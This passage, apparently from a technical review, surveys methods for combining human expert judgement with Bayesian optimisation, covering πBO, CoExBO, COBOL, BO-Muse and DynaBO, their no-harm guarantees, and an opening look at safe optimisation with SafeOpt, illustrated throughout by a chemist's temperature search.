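1. Before the search, the expert looks at 100 random pairs of options and says which of each pair is more likely to be the best location. A Gaussian process turns her answers into g(x, x′), the estimated probability that she prefers x to x′.
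2. The algorithm averages g(x, x′) over all possible rivals x′. This gives each option a preference score, which measures how often it would win against a random opponent. The score replaces the prior over the optimum that πBO requires the expert to state, and it comes with a variance.
3. In each round, the algorithm proposes two candidates. One has the highest upper confidence bound under the ordinary surrogate model. The other has the highest bound under a model that mixes the surrogate with the preference scores.
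4. The software explains both candidates. It shows maps of the surrogate and of the expert's estimated preferences, together with Shapley values, which divide a candidate's score into a contribution from each variable.
5. The expert picks a candidate and runs the experiment. Both models update, and the software displays the probability that she chose correctly.

The mixture weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance. The algorithm adds γt² times the surrogate's variance to the variance of the preference score, so the weight on the expert's preferences at trial t is at most 1/(1 + γt²). With γ at 0.01, this maximum is 50% at trial 10, 20% at trial 20 and 6% at trial 40.

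The search gives less weight from the start to preferences with a high variance, which protects it against an expert who has answered few questions or contradicted herself. This does not protect it against the chemist, who always prefers whichever temperature is closer to 60 °C. Her answers are consistent, so the preference model assigns them a low variance.

The feedback in the last step can also mislead her. Suppose yields rise evenly from 62% at 60 °C to 90% at 95 °C. After her first run at 60 °C, the algorithm offers her 81 °C and 65 °C. She picks 65 °C and gets 66%. With the kernel from the first example, the surrogate now predicts 63.8% at 81 °C, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so the software shows a 59% chance that she chose correctly. A run at 81 °C would have given 79%, but nobody did one, so the feedback relies on the surrogate's prediction for that temperature.

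### Four battery researchers

Adachi and colleagues tested the method with four battery researchers on two electrolyte problems. The goal was to maximise ionic conductivity by adjusting the concentration of a lithium salt and two solvent ratios. One problem used a well-known mixture, and the other used a mixture unfamiliar to all four researchers. Adachi and colleagues simulated the outcomes by adding random noise to curves they had fitted to published measurements.

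In searches of about 40 trials, CoExBO sped up convergence on both problems, and with explanations it outperformed eight alternatives, including manual search, plain Bayesian optimisation and πBO. The explanations also made participants' choices more accurate, most clearly late in the search, when the two candidates were close together and hard to tell apart. Without explanations, accuracy fluctuated widely in those rounds. Displaying the explanations added almost no time, because participants spent most of each round thinking.

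These are good results on realistic problems, but a sample of four can't show how often experts would do this well. Adachi and colleagues ran more systematic tests with simulated experts. CoExBO beat its competitors on four of five mathematical functions. The exception was the Rosenbrock function, which has a single peak and on which human input made little difference. They then varied the simulated expert's accuracy on a four-variable function and included experts whose answers they had reversed. After 100 trials, CoExBO with a reversed expert was no worse than plain Bayesian optimisation.

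The menu probably explains much of this robustness. An expert who always picks the worse candidate can still only pick something the algorithm proposed, and the two candidates become more alike as the weight on her preferences shrinks. (Adachi and colleagues also prove that bad choices do no lasting harm, but only in the long run.)

### How often the expert has to be right

Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, give the expert more options to choose from. In each round, their algorithm finds the option with the highest acquisition score, then adds alternatives that score highly and differ clearly from one another. The expert sees the predictions for each and picks one. The surrogate model learns only from the results of the trials she picks, so the method needs no theory of how she judges. Her mistakes can still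 affect the search, because her choices determine which data it collects.

To find out how often the expert must be right, Savage and del Rio Chanona simulated experts who pick the truly best option offered with a fixed probability and otherwise pick at random. They used test functions drawn from a Gaussian process. With four options, two variables and no measurement noise, the expert-guided search beat plain Bayesian optimisation only when that probability was 75%. With noise at 5% of the function's range, a probability of 25% was enough to match it. At 10% noise, the search with an expert who chose at random did better than the plain algorithm.

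Savage and del Rio Chanona treat 25% as equal to random choice among four options. By their definition, though, an expert set to 25% may also pick the best option by chance the other 75% of the time. This expert would then find it about 44% of the time, and the 75% expert about 81% of the time, so the thresholds are less exact than they look.

A simple calculation shows why noise lowers the bar. Let a be the value of trying the algorithm's favourite, b the value of trying the best option on the menu, and c the average value of all the options. An expert who picks the best with probability p and otherwise picks at random beats the algorithm if

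p > (a − c) / (b − c).

Suppose the best candidate is worth 10 and the average one 4. If the algorithm's top-ranked candidate is worth 8.5, the expert needs a p above 75%. Noise makes the surrogate's ranking less reliable, so the top-ranked candidate is more often an ordinary one. If its value falls to 5.5, the threshold drops to 25%. Noise doesn't affect the simulated expert, which has the true values. Savage and del Rio Chanona suggest that real experts have a similar advantage because they can look past noisy measurements to trends they already know. This is plausible, but the simulation assumes the advantage and doesn't test whether real experts have it.

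In this calculation, noise can make the algorithm's top-ranked option no better than average, but it can't make that option worse than a random choice. Random choice still did better than the algorithm in some tests, including one on a two-variable function with no noise. Savage and del Rio Chanona attribute such results to extra exploration. For the noise-free function, they suspect that the surrogate's length-scale was too long, the same error that hid the narrow peak at 95 °C in the earlier example. Some of the apparent benefit of expert advice may therefore come from making the search less greedy, which a user could do without an expert.

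A perfect expert helped less as the number of variables rose from two to ten. Giving the expert more options to choose from, up to six, generally sped up the search, but it made an adversarial expert slightly more harmful because there was more scope for a bad choice.

Six postgraduate chemical engineers then used the method on two simulated design problems: the shape and operation of a coiled reactor, and a 200-hour process for growing a pigment-producing bacterium, with eight settings for light and nitrogen. They could propose up to eight starting experiments and then made 32 choices. On average they beat plain Bayesian optimisation on both problems. In the bacterial process, much of the gain came from the starting experiments, in which they mostly tried constant settings or steady ramps. The engineers supplied that knowledge before the search began, so the result doesn't show that choosing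 from the menu was worth the effort.

### What a choice means

The participants' comments suggest that any method that learns from choices may be misled, because people do not always choose the option they think best. One participant picked a candidate they expected to be poor, explaining, "I'll select it to stop it getting recommended". Another chose a profile to see more of that type. Participants also often wanted to express dislike of an option. One wished to reject all the options, and another asked never to see a particular one again, but the software allowed neither. Since Savage and del Rio Chanona's algorithm infers nothing from a choice, these motives did not harm its model.

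Experts using CoExBO could give mistaken judgements during the search. The algorithm records each choice as evidence about which option the expert thinks is better. In the example dialogue that Adachi and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the software asks which of two values is larger, and the user picks a candidate because it explores a more uncertain region. That is a sensible reason to run an experiment, but it isn't a judgement about which value is larger, and the preference model will treat it as one.

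A V, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation*, interpret the expert's choices much more specifically. They assume she knows how quickly the objective function changes along each variable, but not where it peaks. When she replaces the algorithm's proposal with her own, the algorithm assumes that her option would have the higher upper confidence bound under the correct kernel. From then on, it accepts only kernel settings that give her option the higher bound.

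This works badly if the expert corrects a proposal for some other reason. Suppose the algorithm proposes 81 °C after the first run and the chemist changes it to 65 °C because she thinks the peak is near 60. With the mean and β from the first example, 65 scores higher than 81 only if the length-scale is below about 5.8 °C. To fit her correction, the algorithm would have to discard the length-scale of 15 °C and treat the yield curve as extremely bumpy. Her false belief about the peak's location would lead the model to a false assumption about smoothness, which she never held. The completed runs would then give almost no information about yields at temperatures ten degrees away.

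A second version of the method limits this danger. The expert names a good region and a bad one, and the algorithm adjusts the kernel to widen the gap between their scores. It stops when the adjusted kernel would fit the data noticeably worse than the best-fitting one.

A V and colleagues tested their approach mainly with simulated experts that ran their own Bayesian optimisation with an accurate kernel and stepped in at every third trial. In one set of tests, they tuned a classifier on ten data sets. On a credit data set, the error was 18.1% with plain Bayesian optimisation, 14.5% when the algorithm ran the expert's suggestions but learned nothing else from them, and 12.7% when the corrections also constrained the kernel. Over half of the improvement on that data set therefore came from running the better experiments the expert suggested, and the rest came from interpreting the expert's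 motives.

When the researchers added random errors to the simulated expert's kernel and exploration setting, the method performed about as well as plain Bayesian optimisation. This suggests that imprecise input removes the method's advantage but does little further harm. But these errors were random, whereas the chemist's corrections would all be biased towards 60 °C.

### Modelling an imperfect partner

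An algorithm could instead try to learn the expert's habits. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm and the person each control one variable. For example, the algorithm might choose the reaction time, and the chemist then sees its choice and sets the temperature. A good reaction time is useless if she picks the wrong temperature, so the algorithm has to predict her choice.

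It does this with a model of the user that has two adjustable traits. The first is conservatism, α, the tendency to update too little. After each result, the user's new belief is

α × old belief + (1 − α) × the belief that Bayes' rule would give.

If the chemist predicts a 45% yield at some setting and Bayes' rule would move her to 85% after a surprising run, an α of 0.75 moves her only to 55%. The second trait is how strongly she is drawn to uncertain options. The algorithm estimates both traits from her choices, simulates how she would respond to different reaction times, and picks the time with the best expected results over several rounds.

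Khoshvishkaie and colleagues report that this planning helps the team find the global maximum as long as the user doesn't explore too much. Their user was a program that followed the same rules as the algorithm's user model, which is the most favourable case. The model also assumes that the user has no prior knowledge of the function. If a real chemist kept returning to 60 °C because of an old belief, the algorithm would probably attribute this to conservatism or reluctance to explore. It might still predict her next choice fairly well, but it would be wrong about what could change her mind. The designers partly allow for such errors by also rewarding the algorithm for choices that look good on its own model.

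### A trial each

In each round of *BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023), the human proposes one experiment, the algorithm proposes another, and the laboratory runs both. This avoids both menus and corrections. The human and the algorithm both receive all the results. The human leads the search, and the algorithm's proposals are meant to break the human's habit of staying close to familiar solutions.

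The method assumes that experts exploit good results too much and explore too little, so it makes the algorithm explore more. It multiplies β in the upper confidence bound by about 7, which makes the bonus for uncertainty about 2.6 times as large. Gupta and colleagues derive the figure of 7 partly from a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. After the chemist's first run at 60 °C, the ordinary rule would put the next run at 39 or 81 °C, while the more exploratory one would put it at 31 or 89 °C. If her own runs are at 55 and 65 °C, the algorithm's run at 89 °C could keep the search from getting stuck near 60 °C.

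Gupta and colleagues prove a regret bound that improves when the human is a real expert. They assume that she keeps an implicit model of the system, that she chooses experiments roughly as an upper confidence bound rule would, and that the gap between her model and reality shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. They describe these conditions as assumptions for the analysis, not as facts about people. An expert who clings to a false belief would violate the last assumption.

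The search still converges if all the assumptions about the human fail, even if she tries to sabotage it, because the algorithm chooses its own trials by a standard method and hers only add data. The algorithm's bound on regret grows at the same rate as the bound for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. However, each round uses two trials, one of them hers, so a saboteur can waste half the trials. With 25 trials, the algorithm would choose only 12 or 13.

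This guarantee requires the algorithm's kernel to suit the objective function. Under a correct kernel, badly chosen experiments can't make the model worse. In practice, Gupta and colleagues estimate the kernel's settings from the data, and a partner could distort these estimates by choosing runs with nearly equal results. Three such runs were enough to favour the wrong length-scale in the earlier example. The guarantee also assumes that the partner reports her results honestly.

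In a test with eight postdocs and postgraduate students, four worked with the algorithm and four worked alone. They tuned two settings of a classifier over 30 trials after three random starting points, then did the same for another type of classifier. The assisted group did better on both tasks. Two settings on a clickable plot are easy to picture, and with four people in each group, differences in skill could explain part of the result.

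### Why experts help early and hinder late

Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, has studied how an expert's usefulness changes during a search. Its engineers develop plasma processes largely by hand, searching for a combination of machine settings that produces an acceptable result on a silicon wafer. Experiments are so expensive that there is rarely enough data for a model accurate to the atomic scale. For *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) therefore built a virtual process game in which people and algorithms could work on the same design problem under controlled conditions.

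The human engineers excelled in the early stages. According to Savage and del Rio Chanona's account of the study, the algorithm was more efficient later, and one suggested reason is that experts often change only one or two variables at a time.

That habit can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose u and v measure how far temperature and reaction time are from their best values, and the yield falls short of its maximum by

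10(u² + v² − 1.8uv) percentage points.

The last term means that the best temperature depends on the reaction time. If the temperature starts at its overall best value and the time is off by one unit, the shortfall is 10 points. Adjusting the temperature as well as possible cuts the shortfall to 1.9 points, an 81% reduction. But each later adjustment to a single variable removes only 19% of what remains. Even if the chemist finds the ideal value every time, she needs 14 more adjustments to bring the shortfall below 0.1 points, and each may take several runs. Changing both variables together could achieve this in one step. A surrogate model can propose such a step once it has enough data to learn how the variables interact.

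This favours letting the expert lead at first and the algorithm later, as the fading weights in πBO and CoExBO roughly do. In Savage and del Rio Chanona's reactor problem, the human advantage also shrank as the search went on. The pattern depends on the expert starting in a sound direction. If the chemist starts in the wrong region, letting her lead would use up early trials in which an algorithm would have explored elsewhere.

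### When the expert follows the algorithm

Combining two sources of judgement works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts which of two candidates is better 70% of the time, and an expert judging alone is also right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the expert and the algorithm are right in 84% of the cases where they agree. If the expert instead copies the algorithm in half the rounds, they agree more often but are right in only 75% of those cases. If she always copies it, the figure falls to 70%, the same as for the algorithm alone.

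CoExBO is vulnerable to this problem because it combines the surrogate and the preference scores as if they were independent measurements. At trial 10, the preference scores can have at most the same weight as the surrogate, and combining the two can reduce the model's standard deviation by up to 29%. If the expert's recent choices only repeat what the maps on her screen showed, the algorithm counts the same evidence twice.

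In their battery study, Adachi and colleagues saw one participant rely heavily on the algorithm's suggestions at first. They identify this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Another participant always followed personal preference, even after the surrogate had improved. Participants also tended to expect the surrogate and its explanations to provide an "oracle" understanding of the whole chemical process, although both were based on very little data. Citing earlier research, Adachi and colleagues argue that explanations and feedback on accuracy reduce automation bias, and they believe their software did so.

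Their data show that the explanations improved accuracy, but not why. A participant could have used the explanations to check her own knowledge, or she could simply have learned to follow the surrogate's predictions. Only in the first case would she still catch the algorithm's mistakes. To tell the two apart, researchers could record each expert's choice before showing her any predictions, let her choose again afterwards, and count how often she abandons a correct answer. Adachi and colleagues did not run this test, and neither did Savage and del Rio Chanona, who show the expert predicted outcomes alongside every option.

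The algorithm's influence can also be useful. Gupta and colleagues worked with a leading specialist on shields that protect spacecraft from debris. For the first eight rounds, the specialist refined familiar designs and appeared to ignore the algorithm's suggestions. Over the next four, the specialist began to build on them. The best design of the experiment followed, with a polymer outer layer in contact with a metal backing, unlike any established flight hardware. This was a single demonstration with no comparison group, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the specialist had seen measured results for the algorithm's designs before building on them. The chemist would likewise have good reason to change her mind if a run at 89 °C gave an 85% yield, but a map predicting a high yield there would only show her what the surrogate model assumes.

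## Limiting the damage from bad advice

Several of the methods described so far come with a no-harm guarantee, a theorem that the algorithm will perform about as well with bad expert input as with none. Most of these theorems concern the limit of many trials. πBO and CoExBO get their guarantees by gradually reducing the expert's influence on a fixed schedule, while other methods compare the advice with the results.

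### What the πBO theorem promises

πBO multiplies each option's acquisition score a(x) by π(x)^(γ/t). Suppose that at trial t it picks option x, while a search without the prior would have picked z. Then

a(x) · π(x)^(γ/t) ≥ a(z) · π(z)^(γ/t),

so a(x) is at least a(z) divided by

C = (max π / min π)^(γ/t),

where max π and min π are the highest and lowest values of the prior anywhere in the search space. A bad prior can therefore only lead the search to options whose scores are within a factor C of the best one. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the loss at trial t is at most C times the loss without the prior. By loss they mean the expected gap between the best result so far and the true optimum, on the least favourable curve that their assumptions allow.

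If the prior's highest value is 100 times its lowest and γ is 10, C is 100 at trial 10, 6.3 at trial 25, 1.6 at trial 100 and 1.05 at trial 1,000. The penalty eventually disappears, but a chemist with 25 runs is guaranteed only that her worst case is no more than 6.3 times as bad as it would be without the prior.

The theorem covers only one acquisition function, expected improvement, which scores each option by its expected gain over the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The search space must be closed and bounded, and the true curve's complexity, as measured by the kernel, must stay below a fixed limit. The kernel's settings must also stay fixed, although Hvarfner and colleagues say the result extends to settings estimated from data. Finally, the prior must be above zero everywhere, because if it is zero at any option, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

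With γ at πBO's usual setting, a tenth of the planned number of trials, C at the last trial is always the tenth root of max π / min π, however large the budget. For the chemist's bell curve around 60 °C, the lowest value is at 120 °C, the far end of her range:

| Standard deviation of her prior | C halfway through the budget | C at the last trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 15 °C | 5.0 | 2.2 |
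| 11.5 °C | 15 | 3.9 |
| 3 °C | 251 | 16 |

The last row would be far worse without the constant of 10⁻¹² that Hvarfner and colleagues add to the prior. These figures are upper limits, and a real search may do much better, but they show how little the theorem guarantees a confident expert within her budget. Hvarfner and colleagues acknowledge that short-term performance depends on the user's choice of π and γ.

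The guarantee also compares the search only with one that uses the same surrogate model without the expert's prior. If the chemist has set a length-scale of 60 °C and that baseline search therefore misses the narrow peak at 95 °C, a no-harm theorem guarantees only that adding her prior won't make the search much worse.

### Good and bad beliefs in CoExBO

The theorem for CoExBO distinguishes good beliefs from bad ones. Adachi and colleagues compare the regret of the candidate that uses the expert's preferences with the regret of the ordinary candidate. Suppose that the surrogate has the same standard deviation σ at both candidates, and write v for the variance of the preference score, converted to the scale of the yields. For a good belief, the ratio of the two regrets after n trials is at most

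R = √[(v + γn²σ²) / (v + γn²σ² + σ²)],

which is always below 1. For a bad belief, the limit is R + D, where D is the gap between the two models' estimates divided by 2β^(1/2)σ.

The theorem makes more sense as a comparison of upper limits on regret than of actual regret, because R is also the ratio of the two models' standard deviations, which set those limits. It can't be right about actual regret, because the ordinary candidate might happen to be the optimum. Its regret would then be zero, and no finite ratio could hold.

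This example shows the size of the effect when γ is 0.01, β^(1/2) is 2 and σ is 5 percentage points. It assumes that the expert answers so consistently that v is negligible, and that her preferences reflect a bad belief, implying a yield 40 points away from the surrogate's estimate. That estimate is the same at both candidates.

| Trials completed | Weight on her preferences | Limit with a good belief | Limit with a bad belief |
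|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 25 | 14% | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |

A limit of 1 gives the same guarantee as searching without the expert. The limit for a bad belief allows about twice the ordinary regret at the start, and this excess takes many trials to disappear. The benefit of a good belief disappears over the same period. Adachi and colleagues write that their no-harm result holds for large t, where γt² is much greater than 1, and concede that the method may do worse than a standard search at first. If γ is 0.01, γt² reaches 1 at trial 10 and passes 10 only at trial 32.

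In addition to using the schedule, CoExBO gives less weight to preferences with high variance. Adachi and colleagues tested how much this adds by putting πBO's rule into their own method. As they made the simulated expert's choices less accurate, the version with πBO's rule became less effective faster than the original. The variance weighting does little to reduce the influence of a firmly held mistake, because its variance is low.

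### Ten laser shots

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* applies the same fading to a problem that allows far fewer trials. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress and heat a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it fuses. The researchers tuned five properties of the laser pulse to maximise the energy released. They limited the search to ten trials because a facility can fire about ten shots on an experimental day. They used a physics simulator in place of a real laser, and changed its physics between training and testing to imitate the gap between simulation and experiment.

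The surrogate was a neural network trained beforehand on related tasks. Two physicists labelled 100 pairs of candidates in about an hour, and two experts then chose between the proposed shots during the search. The method found the best pulse in four shots, while the alternatives needed nine.

The researchers used a γ of 0.1, ten times CoExBO's value, which limits the weight on the experts' preferences to 91% at the first shot, 38% at the fourth and 9% at the tenth. The success therefore came while the experts still had considerable influence. Wrong preferences would have put those same early shots at risk.

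The main text of the fusion paper repeats the claim that even in the worst case, convergence is comparable to or better than that of standard methods, but an appendix limits "no-harm" to "asymptotic safety behavior of the preference contribution". The appendix shows that the weight on the preferences tends to zero as trials accumulate. It doesn't bound the loss over ten shots or show that the pre-trained surrogate is right once it takes over. The researchers tested preference labels with accuracy as low as 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, but they didn't test labels that were consistently wrong, as the chemist's would be.

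### An expert who can only accept or reject

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, replace the fixed schedule with a test that depends on the data. Their algorithm, COBOL, shows the expert one proposed experiment at a time, and she answers "accept" if it seems worth running or "reject" if it doesn't. COBOL assumes that she follows a hidden function g, with

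P(she rejects x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))).

A positive g(x) means the expert is more likely to reject x than accept it. COBOL keeps as a candidate for g every sufficiently smooth function that fits her answers almost as well as the best-fitting one, which gives a range of plausible values of g at each option.

Each round works like this:

1. The algorithm finds the plain candidate, the option with the highest upper confidence bound.
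2. It finds an expert-guided candidate, the option with the highest value of the upper confidence bound minus λ times the lowest plausible g(x).
3. It tests the expert-guided candidate. The candidate passes if its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any option, so that it could still be the best. The surrogate's standard deviation there must also be at least 1/η of its value at the plain candidate. The default η is 3.
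4. If the candidate fails, the algorithm runs the plain candidate without consulting the expert.
5. If it passes and the range of plausible g values there is wide, the algorithm asks the expert. If she rejects the candidate, it starts a new round without running an experiment. If she accepts, or if the range was already narrow, it runs the experiment.

The weight λ rises when even the lowest plausible g at the expert-guided candidate is positive, and falls when it is negative. This steers later candidates towards options the expert is likely to accept, but doesn't measure whether her advice has been good. The protection against bad advice comes from the test in step 3, and Xu and colleagues point out that their no-harm proof doesn't depend on λ.

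The test limits the damage because a candidate that passes can fall short of the optimum by at most some multiple of the surrogate's uncertainty there. A bad choice can therefore cause a large loss only where that uncertainty is high, and running the experiment reduces it. The kernel limits the total uncertainty that experiments can remove, so it also limits the total loss.

Suppose the chemist accepts only temperatures near 60 °C, with the kernel from the first example and β^(1/2) set to 2. After her run at 60 °C gives 62%, the plain candidate is 81 °C and the test rejects any option within about 4.8 degrees of 60, so she could still get a run at 65 °C. If that run gives 66%, the plain candidate moves to about 86 °C and the test rejects anything between 52 and 73 °C. If the expert-guided candidate fell in that range, the algorithm would run 86 °C instead, regardless of her opinion.

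The algorithm is less restrictive with her colleague who favours 95 °C. If a first run there gives 90%, the plain candidates are close by, at 85 and 105 °C, where the surrogate is less uncertain than it was at 81 °C. The algorithm then refuses only suggestions within 3 degrees of 95 °C. It therefore accepts a wider range of an expert's suggestions after good results, even though it never computes her track record.

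### Two bounds and four battery experts

Xu and colleagues prove two bounds that hold together with high probability. One is that after n experiments, the cumulative regret is at most a constant times γ_n√n, where γ_n is the same information term as in the earlier regret bounds. The function g doesn't appear in this bound, so it holds even if the expert is trying to sabotage the search. But "no harm" refers only to the rate at which regret grows, because the constant increases with η. Xu and colleagues put it at (2 + η)/4 times the constant for the standard method, which is 1.25 times for the default η of 3 and 3 times for an η of 10.

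The second bound limits how often the algorithm consults the expert. For the squared exponential kernel with d variables, the number of questions in T rounds is at most a constant times (log T)^(3(d+1)). This grows more slowly than T, so the algorithm eventually almost stops asking. Xu and colleagues call this a handover guarantee. Even with one variable, the exponent is 6, and if we ignore the constant, (log T)^6 doesn't fall below T until T is about 24 million. The number of questions did level off in the experiments, which provide the practical evidence for the handover.

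In the first of these experiments, a simulated expert labelled options on a four-variable test function. At the standard accuracy, the expert accepted the optimum about 95% of the time. Informative labels sped up the search. With random labels, or with reversed labels, which usually marked the optimum as rejected, the search converged about as fast as plain Bayesian optimisation.

The experiments with people are more interesting because the errors were the experts' own. Four experts with postdoctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries worked on four electrolyte problems. Two problems involved familiar liquid mixtures, and two involved newer materials (a polymer composite and an ionic liquid). The experts labelled 50 random options for each problem, and Xu and colleagues fitted a model of the experts' responses to compare algorithms fairly. They also asked the experts to choose experiments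 by hand.

On the familiar problems, COBOL beat all the alternatives. On one of these problems, even the experts' manual choices did better than plain Bayesian optimisation. On the newer materials, their manual choices were worse than random. CoExBO and the method of A V and colleagues, which both rely heavily on the expert, struggled to converge on these materials, while COBOL performed about as well as plain Bayesian optimisation.

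This is the best evidence so far that a method can benefit from good advice and limit the harm from bad advice without being told in advance which it will get. The evidence comes from only four people and four problems, and Xu and colleagues had predicted that the newer materials would be harder for the experts. CoExBO has its own no-harm theorem but still performed poorly within the budget of a real study.

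### Testing a belief before using it

A more direct approach is to check the expert's belief against the data and discard the belief if the two disagree. Statisticians call such a disagreement a prior-data conflict. The usual check is to work out which results the prior makes likely, and then measure how extreme the actual result is by comparison.

In the earlier simplified case, each run gives a direct reading of the best temperature, with an error of 10 °C. The chemist states 60 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, so her prior predicts a first reading around 60 °C, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 10²) = 10.4 °C. A reading of 95 °C is 3.4 standard deviations away, and her prior would produce a reading at least that far from 60 °C less than once in a thousand times. Ordinary updating needed 378 runs to correct her estimate, but the check detects the conflict after one. If she then widens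 her prior's standard deviation to 30 °C, four runs are enough to correct the estimate.

Bad advice is rarely easy to detect in a real search. A prior over the location of the optimum doesn't predict yields, so a measured yield can't directly contradict it. A prior mean function does predict yields, but if the chemist is right to expect 62% at 60 °C and wrong to expect 45% at 95 °C, only a run closer to 95 °C can reveal the error.

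The same problem affects methods that treat an expert's predictions as easily obtained but rough measurements. One such method, the multitask Gaussian process, models the predictions and the real results together and estimates how closely they are correlated. Adachi and colleagues chose not to build on it, citing a 2023 paper by Petrus Mikkola and others for the point that an unreliable source can mislead it.

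Suppose the chemist's predictions match the results near 60 °C, and the model therefore estimates a correlation of 0.9 between them everywhere. Before any runs near 95 °C, her prediction of 45% there would pull the model's estimate down to 45.5% and cut its standard deviation from 15 points to 6.5. The upper confidence bound would fall from 80.7% to 58.6%, below the 62% she already has, so the search would avoid the true optimum. A model that lets reliability vary from place to place, like the trained network of Blumer and colleagues, can avoid this error if it has results from the places where she is wrong.

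### Priors that the algorithm can refuse

Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, use the surrogate model to test a prior over the optimum. People tuning machine-learning models often get new ideas halfway through, so their method, DynaBO, lets users add a prior at any point in the search. Each prior fades as in πBO, but starting from the trial at which the user added it. DynaBO multiplies the acquisition score by the sum of the faded priors.

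To decide whether to accept a prior, DynaBO samples one set of options from it and another from a normal distribution around the best option found so far. It computes an acquisition score for every option and averages the scores in each set. DynaBO accepts the prior if its average exceeds the other by at least a threshold τ. A higher τ rejects more bad priors but also more good ones. Fehring and colleagues recommend an optimistic confidence bound as the score, and suggest treating a rejection as a warning that the user can override.

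The chemist's single run at 60 °C illustrates what this test can detect. Suppose three people each propose a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C, centred on 60, 95 and 25 °C respectively. With the first example's kernel, β^(1/2) at 2, and the same spread for the samples around the best option, their average scores are about 69, 81 and 81, and the average around the best option, also at 60 °C, is 69. A τ of 5 would therefore refuse the chemist's prior at 60 °C and accept the correct one at 95 °C.

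The test would also accept the prior at 25 °C, where the yield might be only 34%. The only run was 35 degrees away from both 25 °C and 95 °C, so the surrogate rates them as equally promising. The test is reliable only where the search has already gathered data.

Fehring and colleagues report that DynaBO outperformed πBO and a second interactive method with every kind of prior they tried, including deceptive priors that pointed to poor regions. They built these priors artificially, and one kind favoured options similar to the current best, which they think is closer to how people behave. A strict τ is most likely to reject this kind, because its samples resemble the ones they are compared with. Fehring and colleagues suggest setting τ according to how much improvement the user thinks is still possible, so the safeguard depends on another of the user's beliefs.

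The theory for DynaBO extends πBO's long-run guarantee to several priors. It assumes a finite number of them, because a user who kept re-entering the same false belief would stop its influence from fading. Fehring and colleagues also state a tighter bound on regret for a prior that concentrates the search in a small region, and say that it holds whether or not the region contains the optimum. This doesn't seem right if regret means the distance from the true optimum. If the best possible yield is 90%, a chemist confined to temperatures that yield at most 70% falls at least 20 points short on every trial. Her total regret then grows at least in proportion to the number of trials, while the bound for trials inside the region grows more slowly.

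### What protection costs

Methods that respond to evidence look better than fixed schedules in the available experiments. In HapBO's worst-case test, too, the only method to recover faster was one that could revise its ideas during the search. But every safeguard here also restricts good advice. Fading priors faster shortens the time a correct one can help, a smaller η means rejecting more of a competent expert's suggestions, and a higher τ means rejecting more good priors. BO-Muse reserves half of the trials for the algorithm even when the human is excellent.

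Xu and colleagues argue that there may be no algorithm that guarantees both faster convergence with good advice and robustness to bad advice. The standard upper confidence bound method already comes close to the best regret rate possible without special information. A method can guarantee a better rate only by assuming that the expert is helpful, so the guarantee doesn't hold when she isn't. Xu and colleagues offer a variant with a guaranteed improvement for users willing to make that assumption. Their argument applies only to guarantees, and COBOL sped up the search on the familiar battery problems without guaranteeing faster convergence.

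The damage is harder to limit when a false belief stops the search from gathering the data that would expose it. In the earlier example, with runs at 60, 80 and 110 °C and an overstated length-scale of 60 °C, the surrogate predicts a yield of about 60% at 95 °C with almost no uncertainty, but the true yield is 90%. If a colleague proposed a prior centred on 95 °C, DynaBO's test would give it an average score of about 60, compared with at least 62 around the best option so far. It would reject this correct prior even with τ at zero. COBOL would also reject a suggestion of 95 °C, because its upper bound there is below the 62% already measured. Both tests rely on the surrogate's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is much too low here.

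The only general defence is to run some trials that neither the expert's belief nor the surrogate has chosen. BOPrO does this with its 10% chance of a random trial. Suppose the narrow peak covers a tenth of the chemist's temperature range and she has 25 runs:

| Share of trials chosen at random | Chance that at least one random trial lands on the peak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 72% |
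| 100% | 93% |

To have a better than even chance of finding the peak at random, she must use more than a quarter of her runs for random trials. The chance falls sharply with more variables. If the peak covers a tenth of the range in each of three variables, even 25 random trials have only a 2.5% chance of landing on it. She can choose temperatures at random only if every temperature in the range is safe to try.

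## Wrong beliefs about what is safe to try

A no-harm guarantee limits how far a search falls short over many trials without limiting the harm a single trial can do. The chemist's vessel fails at 110 °C, so one run above that temperature could injure her and end the search.

The margin for error can be just as small with patients. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, a simulation study of electrical and similar treatments for the brain, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and sensitivity differs from patient to patient. A doctor who assumes that the safe limit for most patients applies to everyone will therefore be wrong about some of them. In the simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation also tried settings at the edges of the permitted range too often, which is especially dangerous if one edge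 is the strongest current allowed.

Safe optimisation methods try to keep every trial within a safety limit. The expert must name at least one safe option and say how quickly the danger can grow as the search moves away from it, but does not have to say where the limit lies.

### How SafeOpt expands from a safe start

The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and others published in 2015. Engineers and medical researchers have since used it or its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. The original version treats an option as safe if its performance stays above a threshold. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extended it to safety limits separate from performance, because the two often conflict. The chemist needs this version, since the highest yields may come at dangerous pressures.

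Call the gap between the vessel's pressure limit and the pressure during a run the safety margin. A run is safe if its margin is zero or more. Before the search, the user supplies a safe starting set, a kernel and a number L, the most that the margin can change per degree. She also supplies a bound on the margin curve's complexity, explained below. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

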